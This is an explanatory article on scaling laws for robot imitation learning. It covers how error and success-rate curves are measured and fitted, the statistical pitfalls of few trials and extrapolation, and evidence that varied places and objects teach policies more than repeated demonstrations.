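# Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Robotics and How Well They Predict Progress Across Tasks

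## Robots that learn from demonstrations, and what a scaling law says

Imitation learning trains robots by example. Instruments record people performing a task many times, and a neural network trains on the recordings until its output matches, as closely as possible, the action a person took in the same situation. The simplest form is called behaviour cloning. A scaling law is an equation that relates the network's error to the amount of data, the size of the network or the computing power used to train it. Researchers took the idea from language models, and since 2024 several universities and companies have reported such curves for robots. A sufficiently accurate curve would let a robot maker predict how much its robots will improve before paying for the recordings.

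### One task, from recording to robot

The most complete public account of the process is *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Its engineers trained a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts. An operator moves a pair of small "leader" arms, and the robot's own arms copy the motion. Thirty times a second, software stores images from three cameras and 16 numbers: seven joint angles and a gripper opening for each arm. A recording of one shirt being folded from start to finish is called a demonstration. The team recorded 5,688 demonstrations, totaling about 131 hours, or an average of 83 seconds each.

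Each instant in a demonstration can serve as a training example. The network receives the images, the current joint angles and the instruction to fold the shirt, and it outputs the next 30 actions, which are target positions for the joints and grippers over one second. The training program compares these with what the operator did in that second and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. In Hugging Face's first runs, it made 200,000 such adjustments, each averaged over a batch of examples. The trained network is called a policy, and it uses what the robot senses to choose the robot's next actions.

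The simplest measure of the gap is the squared difference between predicted and recorded positions. It works badly when operators have different habits. If half of them start with the left sleeve and half with the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is a point between the sleeves, where there is nothing useful to grab. The models Hugging Face used avoid this through flow matching, which generates an action sequence from random noise, so a given attempt can go to one sleeve. Engineers also compute whichever measure they use on demonstrations they kept out of training. The result, called the prediction error or validation loss, shows whether the network has learned something general or memorised its recordings.

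During training, every image comes from a person's folding, mostly folding that went well. Once the policy controls the robot, the images depend on its own earlier actions. If the gripper closes slightly off the hem, the cloth slips, the next image shows a shape that no demonstration contained, and the policy's next action is less accurate. Roboticists call this compounding error. To reduce it, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, had their policy predict a chunk of k actions at a time instead of one. This shortens the task's effective length by a factor of k, so errors have fewer chances to compound.

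A 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell, given in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's book-length survey *Physical AI* (2026), limits the damage. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in situations a demonstrator would reach, its loss over a task of T steps is at most of order εT². The limit grows with the square of T because one early mistake can spoil every step after it. With one error per thousand steps, the expected loss in the worst case is about 5 steps for a 100-step task and about 20 for a 200-step task. A policy that can pick a dropped corner up again loses much less, so Hugging Face also recorded recoveries, in which an operator watched the robot, took over when it got stuck and demonstrated the way out. Under idealised conditions, training on such corrections makes the loss grow with T rather than T².

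Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task, and it can be low even when the demonstrations look adequate. In *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning*, Qiu and Yu (2026) trained an existing robot model on 200 complete demonstrations of towel folding, using a low-cost two-armed robot. It folded the towel in 0 of 28 attempts, usually standing still after lifting the cloth. With 300 demonstrations in stages (grasping, flattening, folding), it succeeded in 7 of 28, though the extra 100 demonstrations may explain some of the improvement. Of the 21 remaining failures, 19 were bad grasps. In some attempts the towel slipped or wrinkled into a shape rare in the data, and the robot hesitated or stopped.

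Hugging Face's first two policies succeeded in 40% and 20% of 20 attempts each, and neither ever succeeded with a crumpled shirt. Its best later policy reached 90% after further training on 1,200 demonstrations, either selected from the old set or newly recorded with one agreed technique. Hugging Face mainly credits the quality of the data. Its results are less clear, because the better demonstrations alone raised one policy's success rate only from 35% to 40%. The large gains came when the team also weighted training towards moments of visible progress and expressed each action relative to the arm's current position. Twenty attempts is also a small sample, so the 90% confidence interval for the best policy's success rate runs from about 72% to 98%.

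### Kinds of data, and training in two stages

Hugging Face's operators used teleoperation, controlling the actual robot from a distance. The recorded motions suit the robot closely because the robot itself made them. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) lists the drawbacks: each hour of recording occupies a robot as well as a person, operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings ends up being useful.

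People can record demonstrations without a robot by using a hand-held gripper. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-fingered version with a GoPro camera mounted on it, and "UMI" has since become a common label for recordings made this way. Someone can take the device into a kitchen and fold a dishcloth, and the demonstration consists of the camera's images and the gripper's path through space. Because the recording doesn't involve a robot arm, engineers have to check afterwards that a real arm can reach the same positions in time.

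Egocentric video, which people record by wearing a camera while they work, doesn't require a gripper either. Software usually estimates where their hands are, and those positions are used in place of robot actions. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours of such video, labelled with actions. Video is easy to gather in quantity, but it contains no motor commands or force measurements, and a human hand can move in ways that a two-fingered gripper cannot.

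Few teams train a policy for a single task from scratch. Most start with a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera views and a written instruction and outputs actions. It is built on a network already trained on images and text. Hugging Face used two such models, π0 and π0.5, each of which joins a vision-language network of about 2 billion parameters to a smaller part of 300 million parameters that generates the motion. Their developers had already trained them on a large mixture of robots and tasks, a stage called pretraining. Hugging Face then trained them further on its shirt data, a narrower stage called post-training or fine-tuning.

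Not every large robot model begins with a vision-language model. Generalist (2026), a company that trains robot models and develops applications with industrial partners, trained about 99% of the parameters of its GEN-1 from scratch. Training is still divided into two stages, and firms hope the first will reduce the data and training needed in the second. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported an average success rate of 83% over ten tasks after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task. With no further training, and one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds placed in the model's short-term input, the average was 59%. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, and much easier than handling a crumpled shirt.

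### The power law and its arithmetic

Generalist had put its hopes for pretraining into an equation some months earlier. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gave the prediction error L on a task, after post-training on a fixed amount of data for that task, as a function of the amount of pretraining data D:

L(D) = (Dc / D)^a

The constant Dc is the amount of data at which the formula would give an error of 1, in whatever units the error has. The exponent a determines how fast the error falls as the amount of data grows. The formula is a power law, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplies the error by a fixed factor, no matter how much data there was to begin with. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line with slope −a.

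Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−a), where a is the scaling law's exponent. If a is 0.5, the error falls by 29%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data, which is four times as much if a is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if a is 0.1.

| Exponent | Cut in error from twice the data | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | 4 times |
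| 0.3 | 19% | 50% | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 13% | 37% | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 7% | 21% | 1,024 times |

Suppose, for illustration, that the error on shirt folding followed such a law and that Hugging Face wanted to halve the error it had reached with 131 hours of data. With an exponent of 0.5, it would need 524 hours, which a small team could record. With an exponent of 0.1, it would need about 134,000 hours, roughly half of what Generalist said it had collected by November 2025. Small differences between low exponents also matter, and it takes careful fitting to tell 0.1 from 0.12. With an exponent of 0.12, halving the error would take about 320 times as much data, less than a third of what an exponent of 0.1 requires.

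Generalist's formula lets the error sink towards zero as the data grow. Many researchers add a term for the error that no amount of data would remove:

L(D) = E + (Dc / D)^a

E is the irreducible error. One obvious source in robotics is that two competent people folding the same shirt will move their hands differently, and no network can predict which of them made a given recording. Irreducible error greatly increases the data needed to reduce the total error. Suppose the total is 1.0, of which 0.2 is irreducible. Halving the total then means reducing the other 0.8 to 0.3. With an exponent of 0.5, that takes about 7 times the data, compared with 4 times if there were no irreducible error. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes about 18,000 times the data, compared with 1,024. Irreducible error need not limit the robot's performance to the same degree, though. A policy that folds the left side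 first when the recording shows the right side first has a large prediction error but may well fold the shirt properly.

Some regular scaling curves are not power laws. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) pretrained a robot model on increasing amounts of data with a fixed computing budget. As the data grew, a real robot's success rate in conditions unlike those of training rose from 8% to 37%, and the error on held-out actions fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the data. Each doubling of the data therefore subtracted a fixed amount from the error, whereas under a power law it would remove a fixed fraction. The line fits the measured points well, but it cannot continue indefinitely because with enough data the error would fall below zero.

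### From language models to robots

The equations come from language modelling, and *Physical AI* recounts their history. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the error of language models on unseen text fell as a power law in model size, amount of training text and computing power, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In a common version of the formula, the error is the sum of an irreducible error, a term that shrinks with model size and a term that shrinks with data. Because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per word fragment, the formula also gives the best way to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computing power should go into a larger model, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work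 traced most of the disagreement to differences in how the two groups had counted parameters and computing power and in their training settings. The exponents therefore depended partly on how they were measured, even in the field where the laws had worked best.

That success set off the search for robot equivalents, as *The Curse of Precision* (2026) describes. Robotics also had a financial reason to look for them. Potter points out that language models could draw on text that already existed, about 300 billion word fragments from the internet in the case of GPT-3, and that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Someone has to pay to have most of the recordings made. With a reliable curve, a company could train on the data it already has, read off the exponent and estimate the return on another hundred thousand hours before commissioning them. Generalist presents its law this way.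 It uses the curve to predict the error that a billion recorded action sequences would give on a set of clothes-handling jobs (sorting, buttoning and hanging garments in a real workplace), and says such estimates guide its conversations with partners.

A partner wants shirts hung, however, and a low prediction error does not guarantee that. *Physical AI* notes that the reasoning used for language models assumes that every unit of data is equally informative, that computing power is the only cost, and that a lower error means a better model. It adds that all three assumptions are harder to justify for physical data. A forecast of what robots will be able to do, and of when one will be worth buying, therefore depends on three conditions. More data, larger models or more computing power must lower the prediction error along a curve that keeps its shape beyond the range already measured. The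 lower error must then lead to more completed tasks. Finally, the gains must reach the tasks that people need done, including those that an average over many tasks would hide.

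## How a robot scaling curve is measured and fitted

To test whether prediction error falls along a steady curve as data increases, researchers train several policies that differ only in how much data they learn from. They might train the same network on 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 hours of demonstrations, compute each policy's error on the same held-out recordings, and plot the errors against hours on logarithmic axes. They then use software to find the equation that fits the points most closely, and use that equation to predict the error for an amount of data that nobody has collected. The procedure also works with model size or computing power in place of hours, and with failure rate in place of prediction error.

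Each step in measuring and fitting a scaling curve can go wrong. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, most of them about language models. Of these, 45 gave an equation, 28 described how they fitted it and 19 included analysis code. When Li and colleagues fitted their own laws to three sets of training runs, every choice they varied affected the result, including the learning rate, the range of model sizes and the starting values of the fitting program.

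### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Holding everything else fixed while varying the amount of data is hard. In the example, the largest dataset is 32 times the size of the smallest. If every policy trains for the same number of steps, the one with 100 hours of data trains on each recording 32 times as often as the one with 3,200. If every policy trains on each recording once, the largest run also uses 32 times as much computation. Both designs are reasonable, but the first measures the effect of more data at a fixed amount of computation, while the second measures the combined effect of more data and more computation.

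Comparing models of different sizes raises a similar problem, because the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) changes with model size. Li and colleagues trained language models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted one scaling law using the best rate for each model and others using a single rate for all models, and the laws differed greatly.

Hours are also a poor measure of robot data. Hugging Face's 131 hours of shirt folding contain about 14 million recorded instants, but they come from only 5,688 demonstrations of one job, and each instant is almost identical to the next. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* argues that robot recordings are so highly correlated that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. In language modelling, returns diminish rapidly once developers repeat the same text more than about four times. Two thousand hours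 of robot data could come from ten kitchens or a thousand, and a policy would probably learn much more about kitchens from the thousand. An exponent measured by adding kitchens may not hold for a company that adds hours in the kitchens it already has.

Some demonstrations do not improve a policy, and some make it worse. *Physical AI* describes CUPID, a method from Agia and colleagues that estimates how a policy's performance would change if a given demonstration were removed. On a simulated benchmark, a policy trained on less than a third of the data, chosen this way, matched the state of the art. A scaling curve plotted against raw hours therefore depends partly on how much of the data is useless.

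Plotting error against computing power avoids counting hours of demonstrations, but it leaves out the cost of collecting them. Fifty people at 13 institutions took a year to record the 76,000 demonstrations in DROID, a public dataset, and the number of arithmetic operations in a training run doesn't include any of their time. The formulas used in language modelling to split a computing budget between model size and data treat the data as free. If each hour of demonstrations is expensive, a robot company may do better with a larger model and less data than these formulas recommend.

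### How many trials a success rate needs

Prediction error is easy to measure because a computer can process thousands of held-out recordings. To measure a success rate, someone has to arrange the objects, start the robot, watch it and put everything back for each trial, so trials are few. If a policy succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 35% to 93% by the exact binomial method. The Wilson formula, an approximation that *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates for every possible result out of ten, gives 40% to 89%. With 70 successes in 100 attempts, the exact interval is about 60% to 79%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many attempts. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that runs each policy ten times per task, recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about single tasks.

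The noise is worse on a logarithmic scale. Seven successes in ten attempts are consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, nearly a factor of ten. Suppose the true failure rate fell from 60% to 30% as the data grew 32-fold, which is a scaling exponent of 0.2. With ten attempts per policy, researchers could easily miss the improvement.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which one policy leads another by 18 percentage points after 20 attempts each, but still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse policy. A separate 2026 survey, also titled *Physical AI*, calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing six policies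 would take more than 2,100 trials.

Robot trials are often not independent, because trials in the same session share an operator, a setup and lighting. If 100 trials are split into ten sessions of ten, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 53 independent trials.

Several groups are trying to get more information from each real trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough and uses graded scores, which give a policy partial credit for nearly finishing. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) supplements a few real trials with many simulated ones. Adding simulated trials may only modestly reduce the number of real ones needed. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one method of combining them saves up to a quarter of the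 real trials when simulated and real outcomes correlate strongly, and none when they barely correlate.

### Blind trials

Running more trials does not remove evaluator bias. An evaluator who knows which policy is new may place an object slightly more favourably or judge a doubtful success generously. The Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to limit this bias in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compares policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

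The robot ran every policy in random order from one starting arrangement of objects before the evaluators set up the next, so a change in lighting affected all the policies alike. The evaluators did not know which policy was running. They restored the objects between runs by matching the live camera image to an overlaid image of the intended scene. Different people later rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them.

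The intervals still describe only one trained copy of each policy, and another copy trained from a different random start might have done better or worse. After finishing the trials, the team also found that it had made an error in normalising the pretraining data. Its scaling experiment compared four amounts of pretraining data on five difficult simulated tasks. Success rates were too low to separate the policies, so the team used the average share of each task completed, with 1,000 simulated trials for each point. When each policy had 15% of the available task data, this average rose steadily with the amount of pretraining data, and every difference was statistically significant.

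Blind comparisons are also of limited use when their uncertainty isn't reported. RoboArena, a seven-institution project, has run hundreds of double-blind comparisons, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

### Choosing the equation

Suppose the six policies in the example have errors of 1.00, 0.93, 0.87, 0.81, 0.76 and 0.71. These invented numbers are much less noisy than most robot measurements. Researchers could fit a straight line to error against the logarithm of the amount of data, a power law with or without irreducible error, or a broken power law, in which the exponent changes at some point. The table gives one example of each, with the broken power law's exponent changing at 6,400 hours, twice the largest dataset.

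| Curve | Largest miss on the six points | Predicted error at 320,000 hours | Hours needed for an error of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line against log data | 1.1% | 0.32 | 36,000 |
| Power law | 0.3% | 0.45 | 111,000 |
| Power law plus irreducible error of 0.4 | 0.5% | 0.53 | 1.3 million |
| Broken law, exponent doubles at 6,400 hours | 0.3% | 0.31 | 27,000 |

All four curves pass within about 1% of every point, so a measurement error of that size would make them indistinguishable. At 100 times the largest dataset, they predict errors from 0.31 to 0.53. The amount of data needed to reach an error of 0.50 differs among them by a factor of almost 50. The broken law is especially hard to rule out because its break lies beyond the data. If the exponent halved at 6,400 hours instead of doubling, the curve would fit the six points just as well and predict an error of 0.55.

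The exponent also depends on the form fitted. It is 0.10 for the plain power law and 0.19 for the one with an irreducible error of 0.4. This distortion, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns about, makes exponents from different studies hard to compare unless the studies treated irreducible error in the same way. Six points is a realistic number for a fit, since Lin and colleagues used six per fit in their 2025 work on new places and objects.

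Even curves of the same form can fit the data almost equally well and give very different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted a power law plus irreducible error to a dataset they had constructed. Two fits, both scoring within 1% of the best possible, differed 74.6-fold in the computing power needed to reach the same error, at 300 times the range of the data. On four published sets of language-model runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend computing the whole range of predictions from nearly optimal fits, which would be sensible in robotics too.

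A more direct check is an extrapolation test, in which researchers fit the curve to smaller runs and compare its prediction with a larger run they left out. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes a flexible family of bending curves, includes held-out points in every plot of results. Such tests are less common elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed reported no meaningful validation, and that researchers do not agree on how far beyond its data a scaling law remains accurate. A successful test at four times the data is only weak evidence that the curve will hold at 100 times. In robotics, the company Figure has reported an extrapolation test for training on human video, but the most careful public test so far is on a different kind of model.

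### The RoboJEPA test

That model is RoboJEPA, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe as a world model (*RoboJEPA*, 2026). It takes in images and an action and predicts what the cameras will see next, as numerical features rather than pixels. It doesn't output actions, so it isn't an imitation policy. To control a robot, a separate program tries thousands of action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. The error therefore measures how well the model predicts the consequences of actions, and its scaling exponents may not hold for policies that copy people.

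The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained eight sizes of the model, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. They measured the average error over nine future steps in scenes absent from training, using recordings of a real arm from DROID and simulated kitchens from RoboCasa. They then fitted four equations to the errors of 47 saved versions of the models with up to 2 billion parameters, and compared the equations' predictions with the errors of 33 saved versions of the 4 and 8 billion parameter models.

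| Equation | Average miss, real arm | Average miss, simulated kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Power law plus irreducible error | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Same, with an exponent that changes with computing power | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken law | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

All four did well, since the errors themselves are around 0.2 and the worst average miss is about 3% of that. The best was

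L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the number of operations used in training, E is the irreducible error, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. On logarithmic axes, the error above E follows a line whose slope is α − 2γ ln C, so it bends instead of running straight. With the published constants for the real arm (α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308), the local exponent rises from about 0.22 at 10^20 operations to about 0.43 at 10^22.

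The bending curve improves faster but also levels off sooner. In the simulated kitchens, its irreducible error is 0.171, compared with 0.075 for the ordinary power law. The two equations give almost the same error for existing models. At 100 times the computing power of the largest run, however, the published constants give an error of 0.137 for the power law and 0.172 for the bending curve, which is about a quarter higher. Zholus and colleagues prefer the bending curve and conclude that the models are close to saturation on their present data, so further progress will probably need more varied recordings.

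The test is good evidence that errors can be predicted a modest distance beyond the fitted models. The largest held-out model has only four times as many parameters as the largest fitted one, and the 47 fitted points come from just six model sizes. The researchers also chose the bending curve because it did best on the held-out models, so they had no unused larger run to test it on. They say in the main text that they fitted only the lowest error at each level of computing power, but in the appendix that they used all 47 saved versions. They also froze the network that turns images into features, and picked it partly because an earlier version had not given predictable scaling. They have released the trained models and code, so others can check some of these choices.

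On a real arm, success at grasping rose from 30% for the smallest model to 67% for the largest, and success at lifting an object rose from 2% to 50%. Success at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere rose from 17% for the smallest model to a peak of 31% at 2 billion parameters, then fell to 27% for the largest. The paper reports 30 attempts per model and task, but 30 attempts can't produce a 2% success rate. If there were 30 attempts at pick-and-place, the 95% interval for the largest model's success rate is about 12% to 46%, and its advantage over the smallest may be due to chance.

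A smooth error curve also did not guarantee steady progress in simulation. When an appliance blocked the robot's direct path to a target, smaller models often beat larger ones. Performance followed computing power closely only after the researchers changed the last phase of training to add sharper images and have the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

### A checklist for robot scaling curves

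- **Range.** By what factor did the data, model size or computing power vary, and how far beyond that range does the forecast go?
- **Number of points.** How many separately trained models does the fit use? Saved versions from a single run do not count as separate models.
- **Held-out prediction.** Did the researchers predict a larger run that they had left out of the fit, and by how much did they miss?
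- **Metric.** Does the curve show prediction error, partial completion or success? If it shows success, how many trials lie behind each point, and did the evaluators know which policy was running?
- **Published data.** Can outsiders get the individual points and the fitting code, and try a different equation?

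## Variety of places, objects and robot bodies against number of demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on whether robots learn more from new places and objects or from more demonstrations. The policies kept improving as the researchers added places and objects, whereas extra demonstrations of the same objects in the same places soon made little difference. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm.

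### Thirty-two places and thirty-two objects

Lin and colleagues concentrated on two tasks. In the pouring task, the robot grasps a capped drinks bottle, tilts it over a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. In the mouse arrangement task, it picks up a computer mouse, sometimes after nudging it straight, and places it on a mouse pad. Each policy learned only one task and combined DINOv2, an image network trained on a large collection of pictures, with a smaller network that generates the motion.

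For each task, the team collected three sets of data: 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. They recorded 120 demonstrations per object or place, and about 90% of the recordings were usable. They then trained 21 policies on each set, varying the number of objects, places or place-object pairs (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32) and the share of demonstrations used (from all of them down to one in 32).

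Every policy made 40 attempts with new objects, in new places, or both. The tests were zero-shot only for the object or the place, since each policy had been trained on the task. An evaluator gave each step of an attempt up to three points, and a policy's score S is the points it earned divided by the maximum possible. For example, pouring earns two points if the bottle ends up over the mug's rim, where only some of the water would go in. The evaluator ran the 21 policies in shuffled order from the same starting positions, without knowing which one was running.

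The researchers then fitted a power law to the gap between each score and a perfect one:

1 − S = B·X^(−a)

X is the number of objects, places or pairs, and B and a are fitted constants. The exponents below come from a fit to the published scores of the policies trained on all the demonstrations.

| What rose from 1 to 32 | Exponent, pouring | Score at 32, pouring | Exponent, mouse | Score at 32, mouse |
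|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one place | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Places, with one object | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Place-object pairs | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Halving the gap takes between 2.3 and 4.4 times as many objects, places or pairs. New objects were easier to handle than new places at first. Training with eight objects gave a score of at least 0.8 on both tasks, while training in eight places gave 0.69 for pouring and 0.60 for the mouse task.

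Lin and colleagues found no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. In a separate experiment, they trained on between 64 and 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places with four objects each. The pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.76 with 200, but was 0.73 with 6,400. The mouse score levelled off at about 0.65 from 800 demonstrations onwards.

### One budget, spent in different ways

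The published scores also allow a direct comparison of policies trained on about the same number of demonstrations.

| Total demonstrations | Pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 230 | 8 | 28 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| About 230 | 16 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| About 230 | 32 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| About 900 | 8 | 113 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| About 900 | 16 | 56 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
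| About 900 | 32 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

With 900 demonstrations, spreading them over 32 pairs instead of 8 cut the gap to a perfect score by more than half on both tasks. Recording four times as many demonstrations with the same 8 pairs brought no improvement. With 230 demonstrations, the advantage of variety is less clear, and the policy trained on the fewest pairs did best at pouring. Seven demonstrations per pair may be too few to learn the pouring motion, but with 40 attempts per policy, some of the difference could be chance.

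Lin and colleagues found that scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair of place and object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. They therefore recommend recording in as many places as possible, with one new object and about 50 demonstrations in each, and consider 32 places generally enough. Bringing more objects to each place helped only when there were few places. With 16 places, the pouring score was 0.74 with one object in each and 0.73 with four, according to figures taken from their charts in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on video of skilled work.

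They tested the recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In eight new places with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding and 90% at unplugging, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. Each figure comes from 40 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for unplugging runs from about 76% to 97%. Results within a place are probably correlated, which would make the interval wider. Pouring, for example, succeeded in all five attempts in four of the places but in only two of five in another.

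Pouring scores also rose with the size of the image network, from 0.66 with the small version of DINOv2 to 0.81 with the medium and 0.90 with the large. Enlarging the network that generates the motion did not help (0.88, 0.90 and 0.83). The score was close to zero when the team trained the large image network from scratch or left its pretrained parameters unchanged. The favourable data curves therefore depend on both pretraining the image network and fine-tuning all of it.

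### Why new places teach more than repetition

If every demonstration of picking up a dark bottle comes from one kitchen with a white table, a policy that reaches for any dark shape on a white background fits the demonstrations as well as one that recognises bottles. A few demonstrations on a dark table would distinguish the two policies, but another hundred on the white table would not.

A simple statistical model gives a similar pattern. Let each place contribute an error with variance p and each demonstration an error of its own with variance d. The average over M places with K demonstrations each then has variance

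p/M + d/(MK)

More demonstrations per place shrink only the second term. If d is ten times p, the variance is 0.138p with 800 demonstrations from 8 places and 0.044p with 800 from 32. Even unlimited demonstrations from the 8 places would leave a variance of 0.125p. The model cannot predict the exponents, because a policy does much more than take an average. But it explains why scores level off and why the level depends on the number of places.

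Work on cameras supports this explanation. *Rethinking Camera Choice* (Xue, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary wrist cameras with fisheye ones, which capture far more of the surroundings. Policies with fisheye cameras overfitted more easily when the training scenes were few and simple, but handled new scenes better than policies with ordinary cameras once the training scenes were varied enough. Lin and colleagues used a fisheye camera, so a robot with a narrower view might gain less from each new place.

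### How far to trust the power law

Lin and colleagues left out the irreducible error because six data points per fit were too few to estimate a third constant. This omission makes long-range forecasts risky. They predicted that reaching a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 place-object pairs, 37 times as many as in their largest dataset, and left testing that prediction to later work.

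The paper's scores allow a small extrapolation test. A power law fitted to the policies trained on 1 to 16 pairs predicts a score of 0.82 for the mouse task at 32 pairs, and the real score was 0.92. For pouring it predicts 0.83, and the real score was 0.88. Both policies did better than predicted, but the forecast for higher scores is unstable. The five-point fit puts the number of pairs needed for a mouse score of 0.99 at about 9,800, eight times the estimate from the six-point fit. The six-point fit also gives a gap of 1.26 for a single pair, although the gap cannot exceed 1. And if even 2% of the points were lost to irreducible error, the score would never reach 0.99.

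The design has other limits. Policies with more data also trained for longer, up to 500,000 training steps compared with 53,000 for the smallest dataset, so the curves combine the effects of data and computation. The tasks have only two or three steps. The towels started out already folded several times and rotated by no more than 15 degrees, which is much easier than starting with crumpled T-shirts, as in Hugging Face's experiment. The team also avoided drawers, because large moving objects in front of the camera confuse the software that tracks the gripper. Lin and colleagues expect that more dexterous tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per pair.

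Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua and the electronics company Xiaomi, ran the closest replication in *Choose What to Manipulate*. They trained 76 policies to throw away a named item or fetch a named drink. A separate detector drew a box around the target, and the policy learned to handle whatever was in the box. Training used between 1 and 16 kinds of object, and the researchers averaged results over five random selections of objects for every number of kinds except the largest. They gave each policy 480 attempts with unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar place, twelve times as many as Lin and colleagues did.

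Variety again helped more than repetition, and the fitted exponents were 0.76 and 0.72, close to the 0.70 for objects in the earlier work. Their 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.5 to 1. On both tasks, curves that level off fitted better than a power law. The comparison doesn't settle which curve is right, because it uses only five sizes and the score includes a bonus for speed. Even so, it makes a forecast of steady gains far beyond 16 objects hard to defend.

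Collecting more demonstrations in the same place with the same objects can help when the main difficulty is precise motion. In simulated assembly tasks, *The Curse of Precision* found that the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, with exponents from 0.06 to 0.72. For a peg with 10 mm of clearance in its hole, the exponent was 0.72, so 2.6 times as many demonstrations would halve the failure rate. With 4 mm of clearance, the exponent was 0.19, and halving the failure rate would take about 38 times as many. Each fit used only a few dataset sizes, with one training run for each. Even so, the results suggest that a factory with one workstation should not assume that 50 demonstrations are enough.

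### Which kinds of variety help

Moving a robot to a new place changes the lighting, table, background and clutter at once. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such factors separately. They removed the demonstrations that varied one factor, or a pair of factors, then put them back in stages and trained a policy at each stage. A power law fitted to as few as four of the resulting success rates predicted the gain from recording more demonstrations of that kind. The team then collected all its new demonstrations for the factors with the steepest curve.

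In simulation, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way gave an average success rate of 67%, compared with 55% when the team divided them equally among the factors. When the researchers fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, varying appearance (lighting, table texture, camera position, clutter) helped most, and varying the positions of the robot and objects more added little. For the task of putting a mouse in a drawer, a curve fitted to results from up to 60 demonstrations with varied table texture and lighting closely matched the results at 80 and 160. This is one of the few extrapolation tests of success rates in robotics, but each real policy had only about 15 trials, so part of the match may be luck. The researchers say that predictions become less precise for larger budgets.

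Positions can still matter for policies that have seen few of them. *MOVE* (2025) proposes changing the layout during each demonstration so that one recording covers many positions. It reports consistent improvements over static scenes across several dataset sizes.

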